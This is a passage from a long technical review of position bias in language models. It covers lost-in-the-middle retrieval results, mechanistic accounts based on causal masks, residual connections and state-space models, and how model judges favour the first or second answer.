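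Models were least accurate with material in the middle as long as the input filled no more than about half the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for material at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for material at the end held up. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B did best with material at the end, then the middle, then the start.

So the dip disappeared because accuracy at the start fell. The way Veseli and colleagues measure the dip makes this easy to miss. They add the start's lead over the middle to the end's lead, and record zero unless both leads are positive. If accuracy is 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 90% at the end, the dip measures 40 points. If accuracy at the start then falls to 65%, the dip measures zero, although the middle is no better and the model is worse overall. When a developer reports that a model no longer overlooks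 the middle, we should ask for its accuracy at each position.

Two other tests gave similar results. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models did best with text near the end of the input and, in long inputs, often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B answered questions about computer code, and its accuracy on COBOL, an old programming language, fell to 40% when the evidence came at the start of a 128,000-token input, the longest this model accepts. This decline is not inevitable either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed accurate on the Balzac texts up to a million tokens.

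Putting an important document first may therefore help in a short input and hurt in one that nearly fills the window.

### Length can hurt wherever the evidence is

A model that finds 60% of facts at every position has a flat accuracy curve and no position bias, but it still misses 40% of them. A longer input can also reduce accuracy more at some positions than at others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered the accuracy of the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo by 3.5 points when the answer came first, but by about 10 points when it was near the middle.

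In the Balzac test, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 79% of stated facts on average across all lengths and 68% at its maximum length. GPT-5-mini found 96% and 89%, while Gemini and DeepSeek stayed at 98% or 99%. These figures are averages over every depth, so the decline in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini at full length isn't just a problem with the middle.

In these tests, the model may have failed to find the facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule that out. They took short problems, put filler between each problem and its final question, and asked the model in a separate run to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error. Its accuracy in solving them was still 24% lower than with the short versions.

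To remove the distraction, they then replaced the filler with blank space, but accuracy still dropped substantially. Next they blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the problem and the question had changed. In one task, Llama had to add three numbers from a list of 50. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 47% when 30,000 blocked tokens separated the list from the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the problem was right beside the question and 30,000 blank tokens came before both.

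Larger models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 blank tokens in the input. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell 7 points and Gemini's rose 6. The experiment shows that a model can recite a text and still fail to use it, but it gives little indication of how often the best models of late 2026 do so.

### When the passage and the question share no words

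Researchers often test how models handle long inputs by planting one sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text. If the question repeats a word from the needle, the model can find it by matching words. A test called NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", uses questions that avoid this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and notice the connection among thousands of other sentences.

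This is much harder for small models, and it quickly gets harder as the input gets longer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of two small models on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering test.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no shared words | 36.7% | 17.2% |
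| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, no shared words | 30.6% | 4.0% |

Neither model is close to the frontier, so the table shows how much the type of question matters rather than what current systems can do. The table also gives reason to distrust a perfect needle score when the needle was easy to match. For example, in a public consultation about closing a street, someone might write only that their mother uses a wheelchair. That comment is about access, but a model asked to find comments about "access" may miss it.

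In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version and used it to test models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of up to a million characters. A model might have to work out that a vegan character can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. Each model also had to cite the lines that supported its answer. The researchers scored these citations separately, which exposed errors that a correct answer would have hidden. When two planted sentences were relevant, models sometimes cited only part of the evidence.

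### Finding ten arguments and weighing ten arguments

The experiments with Wikipedia passages, random codes and NoLiMa test only retrieval, so a model can do well on them without giving every passage the weight it deserves.

Suppose a town asks a model how likely it is that closing Mill Street to cars would bring its shops more customers. The model starts at even odds and reads ten independent arguments. Each of the four in favour should double the odds, and each of the six against should halve them, so the odds should end at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The first, second and last arguments are in favour. If the model overlooks the seven in between, it ends at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

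Suppose the same model can quote all ten arguments perfectly, including the sixth. It would get full marks at every position on a retrieval test, even though the conclusion it gave the town is the opposite of what the evidence supports.

We could catch this by removing one argument at a time. Taking out any of the six opposing arguments should raise the probability from 20% to 33%, but this model would stay at 89%. (Due weight isn't always equal weight, since arguments that overlap should count for less.)

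Finding the relevant facts may still be the main obstacle, in which case better retrieval would largely solve the problem. The best evidence for this comes from Veseli and colleagues, who paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact it depended on. For example, a model might read that Samantha is younger than Julie and that Julie is younger than Julian. The simple question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is. When models got the simple question right, their accuracy on the reasoning question depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all.

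This is a good reason to expect better retrieval to help. But the relevant sentences were all together, and each question could be answered from a few facts without weighing them against each other. Even when Llama-3.1-70B got the simple question right, it got the reasoning question wrong 24% of the time.

Spreading the facts out may itself lower accuracy. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through texts of the maximum length, in nine different patterns. When most of the facts were near the two ends, where a U-shaped curve predicts the best results, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at most 20% of the inference questions right. Gemini and DeepSeek did well with every pattern. The researchers used only one arrangement of the facts for each pattern and prompt, so the exact scores are unreliable, but overlooking the middle can't easily explain Claude's low scores when most of the facts were near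 the ends.

Tests in which every item counts are closer to weighing arguments than retrieval tests are. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. The models followed a smaller share of them as the list grew, but generally did not neglect the middle ones. That is encouraging, though a model can follow each instruction separately, whereas it has to weigh opposing arguments together. In Igoe and colleagues' test, the position of one strong result made almost no difference on average to GPT-5.6-sol's belief. This is better evidence of balanced weighing than a perfect retrieval score, but the lists had only ten short items.

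## Why does position matter inside a language model?

Most large language models are transformers, in which later tokens can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. Position therefore matters even before training, which then strengthens or weakens the effect. Researchers disagree about how much of the lost-in-the-middle curve comes from the transformer's design and how much from training.

### How information moves between tokens

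A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. The model scores how relevant each token is to the one it is revising, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the tokens' information. In "The bakery lost customers because it had no parking", much of the new information in the vector for "it" may come from "bakery".

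The causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Models learn by predicting the next token at every point in a text, and without the mask they could copy that token. With the mask, the first token can contribute to every vector in the text, while the last can contribute only to its own.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and each one divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. In the first layer, token 1 draws only on itself, token 2 takes half from each of the first two, token 3 takes a third from each of the first three, and token 4 takes a quarter from each of the four. So far token 4, from which the model predicts what comes next, draws equally on the whole text. In the second layer it again takes a quarter from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures. The share that comes from token 1 is

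¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

The shares from tokens 2, 3 and 4 are 27%, 15% and 6%. Token 4 never gives token 1 more than a quarter of its attention directly, but after the first layer all four positions carry some of token 1, while only position 4 carries any of token 4. The mask alone therefore favours the start, and more layers strengthen the effect. Token 1's share reaches 72% after three layers and 99.7% after ten.

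Real transformers also have residual connections, which add the output of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If each layer keeps half of its input this way, token 4 draws 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 of its information from tokens 1 to 4 respectively. The first and last tokens now have the largest shares, which makes a U shape.

Most transformers also use a positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order. One kind, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. A more common kind, RoPE, rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, so that the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Both tend to favour nearby tokens. Suppose an encoding halves the attention weight with each step back. After one layer, token 4 gets 53% of its information from itself and only 7% from token 1.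 After two layers without a residual path, it gets 18%, 24%, 29% and 28% from tokens 1 to 4 respectively, so the mask has undone much of the preference for recent tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes this as a trade-off between the encoding, which favours nearby tokens within each layer, and the mask's cumulative effect across layers, which favours the earliest ones.

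These toy calculations show only which positions the design favours when all the content is equally relevant. In a real model, attention also depends on content, so a relevant sentence in the middle can receive most of the weight.

### From four tokens to real models

Wu and colleagues proved that, with a causal mask and no residual path, the last token's information comes almost entirely from the first token once there are enough layers. Large trained models have dozens of layers and don't behave like this. A half-and-half residual path doesn't solve the problem, as the four-token example shows when we add layers:

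| Layers | Share of its own input that each layer keeps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The shape depends on the total amount of mixing across all layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured the mix in each layer of real models by comparing the sizes of the attention output and the existing vector. They used this mix, the mask and the positional encoding to predict how much each token in a text should influence the model's next word. They then measured the actual influence as the change in that word's probability when a token's vector changes slightly.

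They did this for ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They scored each prediction by how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to match the measurement, as a fraction of the text's length. The error averaged 0.62 with no residual path, 0.60 with a half-and-half mix and 0.09 with the measured mix. In six of the models, they also made the output of attention 20% stronger or weaker. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence at each end of the text would rise or fall.

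This is good evidence that the mask, the residual path and the positional encoding shape how much influence each position has. For the models that use ALiBi, the predicted attention weights did not depend on the text's content. The main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, but the measured mix also gave the best predictions at 2,048 tokens.

The theory doesn't imply that every transformer has a U-shaped curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that meets their basic assumptions and gives the middle token 84% of the influence. They also leave open whether uneven influence is why models miss facts in the middle.

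### A bias that exists before training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) objects that measuring the mix in trained models doesn't separate the effect of the design from what the model has learned, and studies transformers with random weights instead. An untrained model has no basis for scoring one token as more relevant than another, so its attention is nearly uniform, as in the four-token example.

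For a long text, the mask alone gives a token that is a fraction x of the way through an influence of

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where H is the number of layers. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.7 at the midpoint and 0.1 nine tenths of the way through. The residual path then adds a spike at the very last token.

Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, and found a U shape that closely matched the theory. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. RoPE rotates vectors, but an untrained model's vectors are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change how well they match on average. This result is compatible with Herasimchyk and colleagues' account of positional encoding, because their account concerns trained models.

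Training didn't even out the influence of different positions. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential in the untrained model, and about 1,000 times in the trained one. Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers of this kind, but says that the bias is not insurmountable.

"Inevitability" fairly describes the untrained baseline, but it's too strong for trained models. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a causal transformer, found nearly all the stated facts at every depth of the Balzac novels. A position with much less influence on average can still have enough when it contains the answer. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that the mask can favour the start and that the residual path can preserve an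 advantage at the end. Neither effect alone guarantees a U shape, because the result also depends on the model's parameters and the data.

The right-hand side of the curve also needs more explanation. In an untrained model, the residual path favours only the last token, and in the four-token example the token just before it has the smallest share. The last token of a prompt is usually punctuation or a formatting marker, so its advantage can't directly help the last argument. In Chowdhury's trained model, however, the favoured region had spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text.

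Positional encoding may account for some of this spread, as may layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, found that stacked layers of causal attention favour early tokens on their own, but adding layer normalisation makes them favour later ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted influence well without treating normalisation as a separate factor, so it may not be needed to explain the overall shape.

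### What training contributes

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang kept the architecture fixed and changed the training task. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall the last few items, up to seven.

Models trained to recall the whole list remembered almost everything, but they tended to begin with the first items, a form of primacy. Models trained to recall the last few items did better with those closest to the end, as expected, since those items were tested more often in training. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but now began its answers from both ends of the list.

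Changing the task changed which end the models favoured, so the design alone doesn't determine the curve, but it does matter. T5 is an encoder-decoder model. The part that reads the input has no causal mask, so every token can draw on those before and after it. On the whole-list task, T5 showed no primacy and was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, showed strong primacy. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy requires both a need to recall the whole list and one-way processing. The T5 result supports this, but T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

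Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and its attention works in both directions. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), it answered perfectly wherever the relevant document appeared, as long as the input was no more than twice the length used in training. With longer inputs, it did best when the document was near where it wrote its answer, and placing it at the start gave no advantage.

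So recency, but not primacy, appeared without a causal mask. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) summarises earlier work that fits this result. That work often attributes primacy to the mask, and recency to the training data and next-token prediction.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Chowdhury's results show that a transformer starts out with a strong positional bias in influence, and Salvatore and colleagues show that the training task affects how much bias appears in its answers. This would also explain how newer models can find facts in the middle of a long input while still using the causal mask.

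### Attention sinks

Attention weights have to add up to one, so a model must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Trained models often put a large share of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it and no other token can change its vector. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. When most of the attention goes to a token that contributes little, the other tokens' vectors stay more distinct.

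The first token may only mark the beginning of the text, and a model can give it a lot of attention while taking little content from it. This attention sink therefore doesn't mean that the first argument in a prompt gets the most weight.

Sinks do seem to help with recall, though. When Salvatore and colleagues disabled the attention layers with strong sinks, the GPT-2 models lost their primacy effect and recalled less of the list overall, although their recall of the last few items hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. But disabling whole layers removes more than the sink, so the experiment can't show that the sink itself gives early items their advantage.

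### The same curve without attention

Mamba is a state-space model, a design without attention. It reads one token at a time and maintains a memory of fixed size, made up of many channels. At each step it multiplies each channel's contents by a retention factor and adds something from the new token. After 50 steps, 0.5% of a token's contribution remains if the factor is 0.9, and 61% if it is 0.99.

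Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Mamba models lists of short facts about who likes whom and then asked about one of them. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with the highest accuracy for facts near the start and end of the list. The advantage at the end follows from Mamba's fading memory, and it shrank when the researchers put random tokens between the list and the question. The curve was also steeper when every fact used the same verb, so accuracy did not depend on position alone.

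The advantage at the start depended on a small set of channels that fade very slowly. Blocking the first fact from entering these channels made the model much worse at recalling it, but blocking it from an equal number of random channels made little difference.

Slow fading alone doesn't explain primacy, because a channel that preserves the first fact for a long time should preserve the middle ones too. The memory normally starts out empty, which may contribute to the effect. When Airlangga and colleagues filled one layer's memory with random values before the text began, accuracy in the middle rose and the curve flattened. According to Airlangga and colleagues, *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found that S4, an earlier state-space design, can also show strong primacy, depending on the initial value of a setting that controls how fast its memory changes.

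The Mamba results show that attention isn't necessary for primacy and recency. The causal mask may still matter in transformers, since two designs can produce the same curve for different reasons. Mamba, recurrent networks and causal transformers all process text in one direction, which may be why they all show primacy.

Even so, one-way processing doesn't determine which end a model favours. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2025) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models. Each prompt repeated one token among random ones, and the study measured how strongly the model expected each token that had followed an earlier repetition. Because the results were averaged over thousands of random prompts, the meaning of the words could not explain a preference for a position. Mistral favoured later repetitions and Falcon-Mamba favoured earlier ones. Gemma's preference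 moved from the middle to the end as the number of repetitions grew. The transformers did not differ consistently from the other models.

### Why would the second of two short answers win?

The mask works the same way whatever the size of the context window, so it doesn't explain why material at the start loses its advantage when an input nearly fills the window. Dream-7B's results suggest that models may handle distances poorly if those distances were rare in their training data, but this is only a guess about other models.

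These theories are less able to explain why many models favour one position even when comparing two brief answers, since a short prompt has no long middle to overlook. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare news summaries in both orders and counted the pairs in which a model chose the same position both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106.

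An explanation of why the second summary wins has to connect its position to approval, and none of the theories of influence does. If recent text has more influence, the second summary's faults should count for more as well as its strengths, so a bad second summary should lose more clearly.

The causal mask may lead a model to prefer the second of two answers. The model processes the second answer with the first already available, so it can represent the second as an improvement on the first, but it can't revise its representation of the first in light of the second. Training data may also contribute, since writers often put a correction or an improved version last. Both ideas are speculative, and neither explains why a model would prefer the second answer when it is worse.

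When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the most recent text when it chooses is its own. Herasimchyk et al. and Chowdhury measured influence at the end of the input, so their results provide little evidence about verdicts that follow several paragraphs of reasoning.

The preferred position also varies. All three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), how often models chose the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs with different models and kinds of text.

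GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but Yagubyan found that it usually preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The model's causal mask and residual connections were presumably the same in both tests, so the reversal probably came from another difference, such as the wording of the prompt or the kind of text it compared.

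## Do models used as judges favour the first or the second answer?

Most model judges tested in 2023 favoured the first answer, but the judges of 2026 have no common preference. When the best of them can tell two answers apart, swapping the order seldom changes their verdict. Order still decides many close comparisons, though, and the layout of the prompt can reverse which position a model favours.

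Developers use model judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and open-ended questions have no answer key. A judge can score one answer at a time or read two answers and pick the better one. The answers have an order only in the second task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges spread quickly after that, although the paper also documented their position bias.

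### The first tests

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. Three models then judged each pair in both orders, picking the better answer or declaring a tie. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 50% and 1%.

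Claude-v1 looked the most biased, favouring the first answer on 75% of pairs and never the second. Part of this was a bias towards the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer on only 11% of pairs and the second on 29%.

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The prompt told ChatGPT to ignore the order of the answers, but Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

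ChatGPT in this test was a GPT-3.5 model, so two teams had found opposite preferences in closely related judges within a few months. Zheng and colleagues asked for a verdict, while Wang and colleagues asked for a score out of ten for each answer before any explanation. Neither team tested whether this difference in prompts caused the opposite preferences. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a similar instability in a judge that could also answer that the two responses were alike. The response it favoured depended on the feature it was comparing and the wording of the question.

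The early work also showed that order matters more when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 46% of questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model. A larger study by Lin Shi and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion, according to Zarei and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues also measured separately whether a judge's verdict changes when it is rerun, whether it changes when the answers swap places, and whether the judge favours one position. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists these measures as repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness.

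### Why the 2026 results seem to conflict

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) concluded in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that position bias had almost disappeared from that year's language-model judges. They used 439 questions from public training datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than rerunning the comparison without a swap. The difference was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

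Other studies from the same year report much higher rates. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and published flip rates for 17 of them. They used answers to the MT-Bench questions, which human experts had compared, and pairs of answers from JudgeBench. JudgeBench is a harder test that covers subjects such as mathematics and coding and labels each pair by which answer is correct. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran swap tests on four small open models. Zarei and colleagues used summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*.

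| Study | Pairs | Judges | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues | Preferred and rejected answers | Five models of 2026 | Up to 6%, after subtracting rerun noise |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | 17 models, 2024 to 2026 | 4% to 19% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench answers | The same 17 models | 2% to 38% |
| Shaik and colleagues | JudgeBench answers | Four small open models | 31% to 50% |
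| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of matched length | Four models, 2024 and 2025 | 24% to 53% |

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the five recent judges, changed about 9% of its verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt again. Its flip rate before the subtraction could therefore have been as high as 15%. But noise can't explain the high rates for the small open models. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdicts changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

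The choice of models explains more. Norman and colleagues found flip rates of about 4% on MT-Bench for three 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fits the claim that position bias has nearly gone. But two other 2026 models had higher rates, 11% for GPT-5.4 and 18% for MiniMax M2.7. All four judges in the summary study were older, so its figures of 24% to 53% don't contradict a claim about the newest models.

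Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before answering would show position bias below 0.05, on a scale where 0 means the first answer wins exactly half the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, scoring 0.038, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. But the researchers had switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the result is weak evidence of how these models judge when they can reason at length.

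Across all 21 models, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. These figures have no sign, so they don't show whether a judge favoured the first or the second answer. A judge with a low figure can still change its verdict often when the order changes. GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of only 0.013, but its verdict changed with the order on 13.7% of pairs.

The high figures are also hard to interpret. In a two-way choice, this kind of bias can't exceed half the flip rate, because the first position wins at most two verdicts out of two in a flipped pair and one out of two in a consistent pair. Qwen3-8B exceeds that limit, with a bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, may be the reason. A fair judge that calls a tie 20% of the time would choose the first answer in only 40% of its verdicts, which would register as a bias of 0.10. The flip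 rates are safer to rely on here.

The paper that claims position bias has nearly disappeared also reports it in all eight of the typed decision models tested. These models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Swapping the order changed 24 in 100 of the worst model's verdicts, beyond rerun noise. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacted to order when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The cause could be the extra training or the missing explanation, and the experiment can't show which.

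### How well the judge can tell the answers apart

The studies differ, so the easiest way to compare them is to follow one model across several. Four of them include GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Study and material | Verdicts that changed with the order | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench answers | 12.7% | Not reported |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench answers | 38.0% | Not reported |
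| Zarei and colleagues, article before the summaries | 28.0% | Second, slightly |
| Zarei and colleagues, article after the summaries | 45.9% | Second |
| *BayesJudge*, news summaries | Not comparable | Second, strongly |
| Yagubyan, answers to 29 questions | Not comparable | First |

The same model's flip rate more than tripled between the easiest material and the hardest. Quoting a judge's flip rate without saying what the judge was comparing is therefore misleading.

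Whether a pair is close also depends on the judge. The JudgeBench pairs were hard for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the correct labels 68% of the time and had a flip rate of 38%. They were easy for Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with the labels 96% of the time and had a flip rate of 2%, lower than its rate on MT-Bench. In the study's detailed figures, flips were at least 1.5 times as common on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench for 10 of the 17 judges, although its text gives 7 of 16.

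Typed decision models give more direct evidence, because their probabilities show how sure they were of each verdict. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of the irrelevant changes they tested, including swapping the answers and claiming that most people preferred one of them. These changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 90%. Order therefore seems to matter mainly when the model is unsure which answer is better.

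One result fits this account less well. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average was almost identical for pairs whose verdict changed with the order (0.876) and pairs whose verdict was stable (0.868). The researchers suggest that all their pairs were similar enough that any of them could leave a judge with little except position to base a verdict on. That is plausible, but two summaries can use similar words and differ in quality, and the study had no human ratings to check how much they differed.

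The quality being judged mattered more than the wording. In a version of the test where judges wrote an analysis first and could call the summaries equal, changing the order still changed their verdicts on informativeness in a median of 43% of pairs, compared with 4% for fluency. To judge informativeness, a model has to decide which facts matter most, and matching the length of the summaries doesn't make that easier.

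A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. The judges that Shaik and colleagues tested matched the JudgeBench labels on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference. The researchers could also partly predict whether swapping the answers would change a model's verdict, using its internal activity just before it gave the first verdict. The prediction was well above chance for Qwen3-8B and modest for Llama-3.1-8B.

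### When a judge can call a tie

A judge that must choose between two nearly equal summaries has no way to indicate that it can't distinguish them, so Zarei and colleagues repeated their test with an "equal" option. The results for GPT-5-mini, with the article placed before the summaries, show how much that option changes the count.

| Outcome across the two orders | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
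|---|---|---|
| Same summary wins both times | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Winner reverses | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| One summary wins in one order, "equal" in the other | – | 26.4% |
| "Equal" both times | – | 12.6% |

The option cut the share of pairs in which the winner reversed when the answers swapped places by more than half, but the share in which the verdict changed at all rose from 27% to 39%. The study tested four judges with two prompt layouts each. Reversals fell in seven of these eight settings, while verdict changes of any kind rose in six.

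Whether to count only reversed winners, or also wins that become ties, depends on how ties are handled. If a person reviews the ties, changing a win to a tie does less harm than reversing the winner. But if the judge's output goes straight into a ranking, a summary that wins in one order and only ties in the other still loses credit because of its position.

Giving a judge the option to call a tie can affect its verdicts even if it almost never uses that option. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on just one of 1,200 pairs. Yet with the option added, the share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order of the summaries rose from 53% to 70%, and the first summary's share of wins rose from 76% to 85%. Adding the option also changes the wording of the prompt, and this judge was evidently sensitive to that.

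Forced choice doesn't by itself explain the gap between the 2026 studies. The recent models whose choices hardly changed with the order also had to pick one of two answers, and the 2023 judges were often inconsistent even though they could declare ties.

### Which position wins

*BayesJudge* allowed ties and used a statistical model to separate the quality of a summary from the effect of its position. This model assumes that position adds a fixed amount β to the judge's score for the first summary and subtracts β from the score for the second, so the odds that the first beats an equally good second are e^(2β). The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two equally good summaries, these imply odds in favour of the second of about 110 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 4.

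Order also affected the three judges at very different rates. On the same summaries, it changed the outcome of 908 pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek model probably has a slight preference for the second summary, since chance alone would produce its 68-to-38 split in that direction less than once in a hundred tries. Even so, it was close enough to neutral that its true β could be zero.

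Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on MT-Bench changed with the order of the answers on only 12% of pairs, so its preference for the second answer can't be strong on all material.

Moving the source article can reverse a judge's preference for the first or second summary. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after both summaries, and counted how often a judge chose the same position in both orders of the summaries.

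| Judge | Article before: first summary | Article before: second summary | Article after: first summary | Article after: second summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and GPT-OSS-120b showed almost no preference with the article last. These results are hard to explain by a tendency to give more weight to recent text, which should have led judges to favour the second summary in both layouts. DeepSeek-V3.1 overwhelmingly chose the first summary when the article came before it.

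One possible explanation is that a model can more easily match a summary to an article when the two are close together, and so detects more of that summary's merits. The experiment didn't test this, but it does show that researchers testing whether a judge favours the first or the second item should vary the rest of the prompt as well as the order.

### A flaw that counts in one order only

To compare two research proposals, a model must find a difference and work out whether it matters. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) turned experiments from published machine-learning papers into proposals of typically about 1,050 words. They made a copy of each with one planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison or a measure that didn't fit the claim. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text. Models read the two versions in both orders and each time chose the one they judged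 sounder.

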